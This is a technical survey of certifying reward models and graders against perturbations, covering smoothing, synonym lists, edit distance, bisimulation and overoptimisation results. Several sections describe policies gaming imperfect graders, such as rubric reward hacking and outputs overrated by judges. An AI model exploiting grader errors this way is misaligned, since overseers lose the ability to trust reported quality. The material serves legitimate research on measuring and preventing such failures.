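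In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) join the generator and the classifier into one network and verify it without sampling. They acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. When verification fails, it produces a picture that people can inspect to see whether the generator or the classifier was at fault. A successful proof produces no picture, so a generator that never makes the difficult cases could go unnoticed. This kind of verification also remains small in scale. For example, one benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) involves certifying robustness to a learned slanting of handwritten digits.

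Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) did without the generator in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*. They find the 500 pictures in the dataset nearest to x and add more noise in the directions in which those pictures differ most, so the certified set is an ellipsoid stretched along those directions. With σ = 0.5, they certified correct answers to whether a person was smiling for 92% of 100 test faces, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. But the same σ describes different amounts of noise in the two methods, and they had not retrained the classifier to handle either kind of noise. The ellipsoid also covers only changes that combine directions in which the 500 pictures differ.

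The method assumes that pictures with similar pixels have similar meanings. It chooses neighbours without regard to their labels, so a smiling face may have neighbours that are not smiling. The ellipsoid could then stretch in the direction that should change the answer. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) certifies predictions against flips in named concepts, which raises a similar difficulty because a flipped concept may also change the correct class.

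### Local robustness as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues accept that a norm ball leaves out many attacks, but defend robustness inside it as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. They doubt that anyone can specify similarity of meaning precisely enough for a proof. If a second network judges similarity, an attacker may be able to fool both at once. They also argue that a model relies on the wrong features if a meaningless change to the pixels alters its answer.

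Their defence includes a theorem about what certified accuracy guarantees when an attacker may alter each test input by up to ε. Accuracy on the altered inputs is at least the certified accuracy at ε, provided that the correct label is constant within ε of every original input and that inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart. The digits at ε = 0.4 show why the label must be constant. People gave different labels to digits altered within that distance, and the guarantee of 87% did not hold against the new labels.

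The argument applies partly to reward models. If adding an invisible pattern of pixels to a generated picture raises its score, the reward model has a defect, and a policy could learn to add the pattern to everything it draws. Failing a robustness test at a small enough radius is therefore good evidence against a reward model. Passing is weaker evidence that the model is good, because a model that gives every picture the same score also passes.

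The right radius is also harder to choose for a grader. Whether a picture matches its prompt may depend on a few pixels, such as one letter on a sign or the number of fingers on a hand. The score should change when those pixels change, but not when equally large changes are made elsewhere. A single radius for all pictures would have to be small enough for the picture where the smallest change matters, and might then rule out few useful attacks on the others.

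True quality can also change gradually, whereas a class label either changes or stays the same. Let q(x) be the true quality of an output on the same scale as the score r(x). For any altered output x',

|r(x') − q(x')| ≤ |r(x) − q(x)| + |r(x') − r(x)| + |q(x) − q(x')|

The left side is the grader's error on the altered output. A certificate limits only the middle term on the right, the change in score. The first term is the grader's error on the original output, which people have to measure by judging that output. The last term is the change in true quality, which the same-answer assumption sets to zero. If a grader overrates the original by 0.4 and a certificate guarantees that the score does not change, the grader still overrates every altered version of equal quality by 0.4.

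Mangal and colleagues' theorem handles the first term by starting from test inputs with known labels. For a reward model, the equivalent would be responses that people have already judged and small alterations of them. But a policy in training writes new responses, which may be far from any that people have judged.

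## Choosing a perturbation set for text and for actions

Text has no equivalent of a pixel change too small to see, so anyone who wants a certificate for a text grader has to decide which altered texts count as close to the original. Researchers have tried lists of synonyms, a limit on the number of replaced words, edit distance, and distance between word vectors. The developer wants the set of texts that deserve the same score as the original, and these four definitions are substitutes that a proof can handle.

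### Listed synonyms

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each word in a text a list of up to eight replacements and certified a classifier's answer for every combination of them. If N(xᵢ) is the list for the word at position i, including the word itself, the perturbation set is

S(x) = { x' : x'ᵢ is in N(xᵢ) for every position i }

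A typical film review in their data has about 10³¹ such variants, too many to test one by one, so they used interval bounds. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, its word vector. For each number, they took the lowest and highest value among the allowed replacements. These intervals form a box that contains every allowed vector, and interval bound propagation uses the box to compute bounds on the output of each layer of the network in turn. They also worked out intervals for attention weights. A word's weight is largest when its own score is as high as its interval allows and every other score is as low as possible.

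Their best network for classifying reviews as positive or negative had a certified accuracy of 74.2%. An attack that searched for harmful combinations of synonyms reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so the certified figure was at most 0.8 percentage points below the true worst-case accuracy. Clean accuracy was 81%, compared with 89% for the same design after ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

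These networks were small. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT, an early transformer, and found them too loose to use. It used smoothing instead and certified 76.45% of the same kind of film reviews. It also reports that an older smoothing method, which swaps words for related ones at random, gained some robustness but lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

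Some robustness figures for synonym lists look like certificates but were measured by running an attack, so a better attack could lower them. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for sorting questions into ten topics. This is the share of correctly classified questions that the network still classified correctly under attack. Without an attack, the network classified only 63.3% of questions correctly, compared with 72.6% after ordinary training.

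A synonym list leaves out every insertion, deletion and change of word order. It also leaves out many words, since almost half of the 50,000 words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary had no replacements. Longer lists would cover more, but a chain of words with similar meanings can link words with very different meanings. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as one word, which would have made the certificate trivial. When they followed the chains of neighbours, they found 19,122 words in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

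Even a single word substitution may not preserve meaning. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that changed its verdict from positive to mixed when an airline's response to delays was called "polite" instead of "thoughtful". They present the change as an error, but "polite" is fainter praise, and a careful human grader might also have lowered the rating.

### A number of replaced tokens

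A simpler set limits how many tokens can change. A token is a word or part of a word that a language model processes as one unit. Any token may replace any other, so nobody has to write a list of allowed replacements. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) defends this choice as closer to real noisy inputs. The standard certificate comes from RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the method as similar to Gaussian smoothing, except that it hides random words in each copy of the text instead of adding noise.

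The proof is shorter than the one for Gaussian noise. Suppose a text has L tokens and the grader sees k of them, chosen at random. An attacker replaces r tokens. Now use the same random choice of visible positions for the original and the altered text. If no changed token is visible, the grader receives exactly the same input both times and has to give the same answer. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of the C(L, k) possible choices, C(L − r, k) avoid all the changed tokens. The two answers can therefore differ on at most a share

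Δ = 1 − C(L − r, k) / C(L, k)

of the choices, and no class can gain or lose more than Δ of the vote. With two classes, the answer is safe if the winner's share exceeds ½ + Δ. With more classes, the winner may lose Δ while the runner-up gains Δ, so the winner needs a lead of more than 2Δ.

If a response has 200 tokens and the grader sees 20 of them, replacing one token gives Δ = 0.1 and replacing five gives Δ = 0.413. Certifying five changes therefore requires a top vote share above 0.913, and certifying six requires one above 0.973. Seven changes give Δ = 0.527, so even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify them. The next table shows how this limit depends on the number of visible tokens.

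| Visible tokens out of 200 | Vote needed to certify one change | Most changes that any vote can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | impossible | 0 |
| 60 | above 0.80 | 1 |
| 40 | above 0.70 | 3 |
| 20 | above 0.60 | 6 |
| 10 | above 0.55 | 13 |

For a single change, Δ is exactly k/L, so a grader that receives half or more of the text can't certify even one change. To certify six changes, the grader can receive only a tenth of the text.

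The same argument applies to a numerical score. If the score lies between 0 and 1, its average over the random choices moves by at most Δ. In the example, replacing one token can move the average by up to 0.1. If two responses have average scores of 0.8 and 0.6, their order is guaranteed if one token changes in one of them, but not if one token changes in each. *RobustMask* (2025) applies word hiding to models that rank documents, the closest published use to a reward model comparing responses.

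A tenth of a film review is often enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film, because reviewers tend to repeat themselves, but a tenth of a proof or program is rarely enough to tell whether it is correct. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy falls when tokens are hidden on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gets about 25%. A language model they had fine-tuned to cope with hidden tokens scored 68.3% with 90% of the tokens visible and 34.2% with 10% visible.

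Cheng and colleagues report a median certified radius of eight tokens with 70% of the tokens visible, where the table above would allow none. The discrepancy comes from an algebra error. Let ρ be the probability that no changed token is visible, so that Δ = 1 − ρ. They derive the correct condition in their proof, a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ), but use 1 − 2ρ in their theorem and algorithm, which is smaller by 1. With 70% visible and one change, ρ is 0.3, so the correct condition requires a lead of more than 1.4. No lead can exceed 1, so the radii reported at this setting do not follow from the proof. The error does not affect their measurements under attack. Under one standard attack, the original model gave harmful answers 84.2% of the time and theirs 1.2%.

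### The CluCERT results

Wang and colleagues tried to keep the text readable by filling the gaps. A language model first cuts the text down to its most important words. The method then makes 1,000 copies in which synonyms replace randomly chosen words, groups the copies by meaning, and takes the vote only within the largest group. With GPT-3.5 as the base classifier, they compared the method's average certified radius with that of plain word hiding.

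| Task | Word hiding | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|
| Short film-review sentences, favourable or not | 1.24 words | 1.58 words |
| News articles, four topics | 2.78 words | 3.51 words |
| School mathematics problems | 0.80 words | 1.16 words |

The radii are small, and the figures in the preprint *CluCERT* (2025) are better read as estimates than as proofs. The bound multiplies Δ by a factor meant to reflect how often the answer changes when a changed word is visible. A valid factor would have to cover the worst case, but the paper's appendix approximates the factor by the observed vote, assuming that the model's answer is independent of whether a changed word is visible.

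The proof also requires that hidden words have no influence on the copy. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so a word that an attacker has changed still affects the copies that were supposed to hide it. Voting only within the largest group is another problem because the share among the surviving copies can change by more than the share among all copies, as Khilji and colleagues identified in Gaussian smoothing. Finally, the radius counts words in the shortened text, so the certificate doesn't cover the possibility that a change to the original leads the language model to keep different words.

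Even a radius of 1 breaks the same-answer assumption on the mathematics problems, because the stated guarantee covers replacing one number with another. If an attacker changes "Ann has three apples" to "Ann has five apples", the correct answer usually changes.

### Edit distance

Counting replaced tokens only works for texts of equal length. If someone inserts a word near the start, every later word shifts by one place, and almost every position differs. Edit distance avoids this by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

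The certificate comes from deleting words instead of hiding them. Each word is deleted with probability p, and the remaining words close up without a gap, so texts of different lengths can leave the same words. If all r edited words are deleted, which happens with probability pʳ, the grader receives the same input for both texts. The vote therefore moves by at most 1 − pʳ, the bound that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses. With p = 0.9, certifying six edits requires a vote above 0.969, and seven edits cannot be certified. This is almost exactly the limit for hiding 90% of the words, but it also covers insertions and deletions.

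*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the deletion rate with the length of the text. In one setting for film reviews, the classifier receives about 23 words of any long review, whether it has 300 words or 900. The varying rate complicates the proof, because an insertion lengthens the text and so changes the rate. *AdaptDel* handles this by computing the worst case separately for each possible number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

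The table compares their method with plain word hiding on four tasks. Both methods remove 90% of the words in a text of average length. The radius is measured in words and averaged over texts, with misclassified texts counted as zero.

| Task | Average length | Ordinary accuracy | Word hiding: accuracy, radius | Adaptive deletion: accuracy, radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating of a review, one to five | 134 words | 69.3% | 57.2%, 0.61 | 57.0%, 0.99 |
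| Film review, favourable or not | 231 words | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2.33 | 88.0%, 2.86 |
| Spam or ordinary email | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.7%, 5.09 | 97.7%, 6.25 |
| Reliable or unreliable news | 270 words | 99.2% | 97.9%, 4.83 | 97.9%, 5.65 |

The method works best where evidence is spread throughout the text. A spam filter given about 11 words of a long email is still right 97.7% of the time, and its average radius rises to 11.6 words. Predicting a star rating is closer to what a reward model does, because the classifier has to separate neighbouring grades. On that task, accuracy falls by 12 points, the average radius stays below one word, and at least half of the reviews get no certificate.

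A radius of a few words contains many texts. Using adaptive deletion on film reviews, Huang and colleagues count at least 6 × 10¹⁴ texts in the median certified set. Most of these are nonsense, because any word may replace any other. The synonym set of Jia and colleagues is larger, at about 10³¹ texts for the median review, but it does not contain the edit set. It also includes texts with dozens of changed words, which an edit certificate would never cover. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

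### Distance in embedding space

The smoothing theorem for images applies to text without a new proof if the developer adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. However, it is hard to tell which changes to the actual text fall within the resulting ℓ2 radius.

The certified ball contains a continuum of vectors, but only a few isolated points in the embedding space correspond to tokens. If the certified radius is 0.8 and the nearest other token is at a distance of 1, the ball contains no altered text. Insertions are even harder to cover, because each one shifts every later token into a new position and so changes almost every vector. Huang and colleagues note that such certificates typically fail to cover even a single edit. These certificates would protect a model against someone who could alter the vectors directly, but neither a policy nor an ordinary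 user can do that.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) combines the two approaches by showing the model a random subset of the tokens and adding Gaussian noise to their vectors. The certificate depends on both how many tokens are replaced and how far their vectors move, so replacing a token with a nearby one counts for less than replacing it with a distant one. To cover text that an attacker adds at the end of a prompt, the method reserves a fixed number of dummy tokens there and treats the added text as a replacement for them.

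Defining the perturbation set by distance between word vectors is an improvement only if nearby tokens have similar effects on quality. Ordinary word vectors reflect which words occur in similar contexts, so opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" are often close together. For this reason, Jia and colleagues built their lists of allowed substitutions from vectors adjusted to push opposites apart.

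### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take, and the policy answers in 21 words:

"Adults can take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every six hours. Do not take more than eight tablets in a day."

The answer is correct, and the grader approves it. Replacing "eight" with "eighty" makes it recommend a limit that could kill the user. Deleting "not" turns the warning into an instruction to exceed the limit, and inserting "not" after "can" makes the first sentence false. Each change is a single edit, so any certificate that covers one arbitrary edit guarantees that the grader approves all three altered answers. The assumption that every text within the radius deserves the same verdict therefore holds for this answer only when the radius is zero.

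The same advice could be reworded as "The daily maximum is 4 g of paracetamol, so a grown person may have 1 g four times, leaving six hours between doses." This version deserves about the same score, but turning the original into it takes 22 edits. Certifying 22 edits would require a deletion rate of about 97%, which leaves the grader less than one word of the answer on average. A radius of 22 would also force the grader to give the same verdict to every text of up to 22 words, because a 21-word answer can be turned into any of them with at most 22 edits.

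No radius avoids both problems, because the harmful changes are closer than the harmless rewording. A synonym list checked by a person can exclude the harmful changes by allowing "pills" for "tablets" without allowing changes to any number or any "not". The same-answer assumption then holds, but the certificate covers only a handful of variants and still doesn't cover the rewording.

Using a different embedding does not solve the problem either. Changing "eight" to "nine" makes no difference to the quality of a story about a child who finds eight shells, but it makes the advice in the dosage answer wrong. The distance between the two word vectors is the same in both cases, so any radius large enough to allow the change in the story also allows it in the medical advice. A suitable distance would have to depend on the prompt and on the sentence's purpose, so it would be as hard to build as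 the aligned distance for images.

### Using a model to judge sameness

The developer could instead have another language model decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, use such a judge to certify models that take a picture and a question and reply in text. They add Gaussian noise to the picture many times and collect the replies. Two replies rarely match word for word, so the judge groups those with the same meaning, and the largest group wins the vote. The certificate guarantees that the reply keeps its meaning when the picture changes slightly.

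The judge makes mistakes, and the proof allows for them. Suppose there are only two possible meanings and the judge gets each reply wrong with probability ε, which is below one half. If the true share of the winning meaning is p, the judge's count will show

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

on average. Random mistakes of this kind pull the count towards one half. A majority in the count therefore implies a true majority at least as large, and the developer doesn't even need to know ε.

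This depends on the judge being equally unreliable about both meanings. Suppose that 45% of the replies are harmless, and that the judge labels all of these correctly but also labels a fifth of the harmful ones harmless. It then counts 45% + 11% = 56% as harmless, so it reports a harmless majority when most of the replies are harmful, even though its overall error rate is only 11%. Under the proof's assumption, with error rates of 20% in both directions, it would have counted 47% as harmless, and the method would not have certified the reply as harmless.

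A learned model that judges whether two texts mean the same thing is itself a grader, and nobody has certified it. Its errors are likely to be systematic, and training would reward a policy for finding them. If the developer uses this judge to define the perturbation set, the certificate holds for the texts that the judge classifies as equivalent. In the dosage example, a judge that missed the difference between "eight" and "eighty" would put the dangerous answer back into the set.

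Defining the perturbation set with a judge model is also impractical. The judge can't list all the texts with the same meaning as a given one, and neither smoothing nor interval bounds can start from a set defined only by another model's answers. Seferis and colleagues avoid this problem by applying noise to a picture, where the ℓ2 ball is well defined, and using the judge only to compare outputs.

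### Motor commands and sensor readings

Some graders score actions instead of text. For a robot, much of the input is numerical, such as joint angles, motor torques, and distances from a sensor. These have units and natural norms, so the methods for images carry over more easily than they do to text.

Researchers have also extended smoothing to reinforcement learning. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) cites two such methods, Policy Smoothing and CROP. Both address attacks that alter the observations a policy receives while it acts. This is harder than certifying a single image, because each action affects the next observation and the attacker can adapt to earlier steps.

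Policy Smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. Let δₜ be the attacker's change at step t, and let B be the total size of the attack over the whole run, the square root of the sum of all the ‖δₜ‖₂². If the noisy policy completes its task with probability p when nobody interferes, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

This is the bound for a smoothed score, applied to an attack on the whole run instead of on a single input. With p = 95%, σ = 0.2 and B = 0.2, the policy succeeds at least 74% of the time. However, an attacker who spreads B = 0.2 evenly over 100 steps can change each observation by only 0.02. CROP gives a lower bound on total reward too, and also certifies that the policy's chosen action at a given step stays the same.

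These certificates limit how much misleading observations can reduce the policy's total reward, and they take the reward function as given. If a learned reward model overrates the robot's behavior, the certificate still guarantees a minimum total reward under attack, but that total overstates how well the robot behaves.

The size of a change to an action, as measured by a norm, does not always match how much the change matters. A gripper that closes one millimetre less may drop a glass, while a much larger change in the arm's path through empty space may have no effect. Engineers can often identify such cases from the mechanics and choose a smaller radius near contact. For robots that choose from a fixed set of commands, such as opening the gripper or turning left slowly, Seferis and colleagues treat each command as a class. Their certificate guarantees that the command stays the same under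 small changes to the camera image, so they do not need to define a distance between commands.

### Tool calls, file edits and plans

A software agent's actions can be written as text, but a small change in the text can greatly change the result. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove an outdated backup, and it runs a command that deletes the folder "backup-old". If one word of the command changes and it deletes "backup-new" instead, the user loses the only current copy. Conversely, an agent can write a file under its final name, or write it under a temporary name and rename it later. The logs differ, but the folder ends up the same. Edit distance between logs can therefore be small when the outcomes are very different and large when they are the same, as with the dosage answer.

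Comparing the resulting states is more promising. The theory of reinforcement learning has an established way to do this, called bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every available action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. This is all or nothing, so there is also a graded version. It defines the distance between states s and t by

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W( P(s, a), P(t, a) ) ]

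Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, P(s, a) is the probability distribution over the next state, and γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. W measures the difference between two distributions as the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other, with d as the distance between states. The definition of d refers to itself, but it has exactly one bounded solution, which one can find by starting with d = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly.

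Unlike any of the text distances, this distance guarantees that the best total future rewards from s and t differ by at most d(s, t). Close states therefore have similar values by construction.

This distance can also detect damage that is not yet visible. For example, two computers may have the same working files when only one still has its backup. Everyday actions have the same results on both, and comparing the working files alone would show no difference. But restoring from the backup earns a reward of 1 on the machine that has one and 0 on the other, so the distance between the two states is at least 1.

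Computing d, however, requires the reward R. If R is the true reward, the developer already has what the reward model was meant to approximate. If R is the reward model's own score, the argument is circular. Two states that the reward model wrongly scores alike, now and after every later action, have a distance of zero, so the certificate treats them as interchangeable.

The definition also requires P, the consequences of every possible action. For files in an isolated test environment, the developer can run the commands and inspect the results. For an email to a customer or a change to a shared database, the consequences depend on people and systems outside the test environment. The developer also has to decide what the state includes. If it includes only the files, two runs that leave identical files count as equal, even if one of them also sent a copy to a stranger. Since the formula takes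 a maximum over all actions and refers to all later states, computing it exactly is feasible only for small problems, and a learned approximation would itself need to be checked.

If the developer can run the agent's actions in isolation and record the result, the grader can score the final state and a list of outside effects instead of the sequence of commands. Two sequences with the same record then get the same score, so no certificate is needed for them. A plan that hasn't been carried out has no final state, so the developer would have to predict one.

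## What a guarantee must say when a policy is optimised against the grader

A certificate proves that a reward model's score is stable near one particular output. But a developer who trains a policy against the reward model needs a guarantee that a high score means high quality for whatever the policy produces, because the policy determines which outputs are scored.

### From one output to every policy

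As before, let r(x) be the score of an output x and q(x) its true quality on the same scale. A certificate for a score has the form

|r(x') − r(x)| ≤ Δ for every x' in S(x)

True quality does not appear in it, and during training the developer sees x only after the policy has found it and collected the reward. The assurance that the developer wants is

r(x) − q(x) ≤ ε for every output x

This limits how far the reward model can overrate anything, including outputs that no policy would ever write. A weaker version averages over each policy's outputs:

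E_π[ r(x) ] − E_π[ q(x) ] ≤ ε for every policy π in Π

where Π is the set of policies that training might produce. If Π contains every possible policy, the two versions are equivalent, because one of those policies always writes the most overrated output. The weaker version is easier to satisfy only if something confines training to a smaller set.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose a guarantee of this policy-level kind for learned simulators, in which developers train agents before using them in the real environment. They look for the simulator M̂ that minimises

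max over π in Π of | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |

where V_π(M) is the total reward that π earns in the real environment M. They reject average predictive accuracy as a goal, because a simulator can be 99% accurate and still be wrong about one crucial step that a policy learns to repeat. They also reject a guarantee that covers only the value of the best policy, since a simulator could satisfy it while misjudging all the others. They suggest the same approach for reward hacking, but their experiments use control tasks, where they can compare the simulator with the real environment. For a reward model, the comparison would need people to judge the outputs.

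### Covering the outputs with certificates

A developer cannot build the policy-level guarantee by having people judge many outputs and certifying a ball around each, because there are too many possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ strings of 200 tokens. Word hiding can certify at most six substitutions when the grader receives a tenth of such a text, and about 10³⁹ strings lie within six substitutions of a given answer. Covering all the strings would therefore take at least 10⁹⁰⁰ balls, each with a human judgement at its centre.

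Most of those strings are gibberish that an ordinary language model would almost never write, so the count shows only that the balls cannot cover the whole space. But even a much smaller space would be too large to cover. If only two tokens made sense at each position, whatever the other tokens were, there would be about 10⁶⁰ sensible answers, and a ball of six substitutions would contain fewer than 10¹¹ of them.

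A Lipschitz network avoids the counting problem because its bound K holds around every output. But it can still overrate a whole region of outputs, as long as the score rises gradually towards that region.

### Reward models under rewording

The counting argument doesn't show that reward models make mistakes between the balls. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested for such mistakes in *reWordBench* by changing texts in ways that should not affect which of two responses is better. They applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a standard benchmark where a reward model should score the better response in each pair higher. Some changes only add spaces around punctuation marks, while others paraphrase the text, add typing errors or rename the variables in a program. Since a typing error might reasonably lower a response's score, they mostly changed both responses in the same way and checked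 only which one scored higher.

Ten leading reward models consistently lost accuracy when the wording or format of their inputs changed, and some fell below the 50% expected from guessing. In the mathematics questions, the correct response always gave its final answer in a box and the wrong one gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case. The most accurate of the seven models that output a score lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes, so the ranking of reward models also depended on the wording.

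Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. If s is the human rating of x, and x̃ is a paraphrase of x, the loss is the average of

(r(x) − s)² + α(r(x) − r(x̃))²

The second term penalises instability directly, and α sets its weight. The table compares this model with one trained without the second term.

| Type of prompt | Standard: original pairs | Standard: altered pairs | Paraphrase-trained: original pairs | Paraphrase-trained: altered pairs |
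|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases also helped with other kinds of change, roughly halving the loss of accuracy on chat. On safety, the paraphrase-trained model lost fewer points of accuracy than the standard model when the text changed, but it was less accurate on both the original and the altered pairs.

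More stable scores improved selection somewhat. A language model judge preferred the paraphrase-trained reward model's results in up to 59% of comparisons when each reward model picked the best of 64 responses or those picks were used as training data. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand, so a few of the measured failures may reflect real changes in meaning.

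*RMGAP* (2026) varies the prompt instead. Each item contains four responses in different styles and, for each style, three equivalent prompts requesting it. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent reward model, averaged 70%. This score does not separate failures to recognise the requested style from different reactions to equivalent prompts.

These benchmarks test fixed texts that nobody chose for their high scores, so people trying to mislead automated judges will probably find worse errors. Benchmark accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how useful a grader is in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that finer-grained ratings often improved training results without consistently making the judge more accurate.

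### True quality while the score rises

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models. The large model's score, which they call the gold score, rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

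With d = √KL, the gain in gold score from best-of-n closely followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the size of the smaller reward model and on how much data it learned from. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. They chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a different curve but also rose and fell.

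The same pattern appears when the grader is a capable language model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with rubrics, which list criteria for each prompt. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged a response to meet. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In a run on science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

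Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge could not explain this, because it would shift that judge's curve without changing its shape. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could also change as the policy changes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise, with optimisation increasing the bias.

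*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how a judge's errors build up. Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly gave credit for about 10% of all criteria in medical responses, according to a majority of three stronger models. During training, the paper tracked the credits the policy had gained since the previous checkpoint. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% later. The 10% and the 39% have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable. But the measure and the judge stayed the same as the rate rose from 39% to 65%, so a test on the starting model's responses would not have revealed the rise.

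With a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, between 15% and 21% of the new credits were still wrong. The trained policy scored well on the rubrics even when the stronger models graded it. But when strong models judged whole responses without a rubric, they preferred the responses from before training. Training had made the responses more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less factually correct and less concise. So a guarantee that the judge applies its rubric correctly would not have been enough.

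### Staying near a reference model

One reply is that best-of-n and the KL penalty both keep the policy near a reference model, so the reward model may need to be accurate only on outputs that the reference model is likely to write. Ono and colleagues likewise link reward hacking to the policy's drift away from the reward model's training data.

A reward model can be right about 99.9% of the reference model's outputs, and best-of-n can still return a bad output most of the time. Suppose the other 0.1% are bad but receive the highest scores. Best-of-1,000 returns a bad output whenever at least one of its 1,000 draws is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

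Still, best-of-n can raise the probability of a rare output only so far. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities. Let F(x) be the probability that a single output from the reference model scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If the number of possible outputs is finite and no two have the same score, best-of-n returns x with probability

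F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ

Best-of-n returns x with probability at most n times F(x) − F⁻(x), the reference model's probability of writing x. Selection therefore makes any output, or any group of outputs, at most n times as likely. If the reward model seriously overrates only one in a million of the reference model's samples, best-of-1,000 returns such an output at most 0.1% of the time. The table assumes the worst case, in which the overrated outputs always score highest.

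| n | Upper bound on KL divergence | Chance of returning an error, if 0.1% of outputs are overrated | Chance if one in a million is overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | over 99.99% | 1.0% |

This is a guarantee about a policy, and it doesn't involve a norm ball. But the developer has to know the error rate on the reference model's outputs. To establish with 95% confidence that this rate is below one in a million, people would have to judge about three million random outputs without finding a serious error.

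The bound on KL divergence in the table is

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. Many earlier papers treated it as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. If the reference model has two equally likely outputs, for example, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is.

Reinforcement learning under the same KL limit gives much weaker protection against rare errors. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so a policy can make a few outputs vastly more likely and remain within the limit. If the overrated outputs have total probability p under the reference model and s under the policy, the KL divergence can be as low as

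s · log(s/p) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − p))

If the original policy produces a given set of outputs with probability p of one in a million, a KL limit of 5.91 nats allows the optimised policy to produce them with probability s of up to about 48%. Best-of-1,000 sampling has the same KL bound, but its s cannot exceed 0.1%.

A stricter measure of distance would close this gap. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds how far best-of-n moves a policy, using the Rényi divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence at α = 1. Larger values of α give more weight to large increases in probability. As α goes to infinity, the bound approaches log n, and the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output's probability rises. To get the protection of best-of-n during reinforcement learning, a developer would have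 to limit this factor.

Experiments also suggest that the same KL limit allows different amounts of optimisation depending on the method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. In their setup, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and it did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence.

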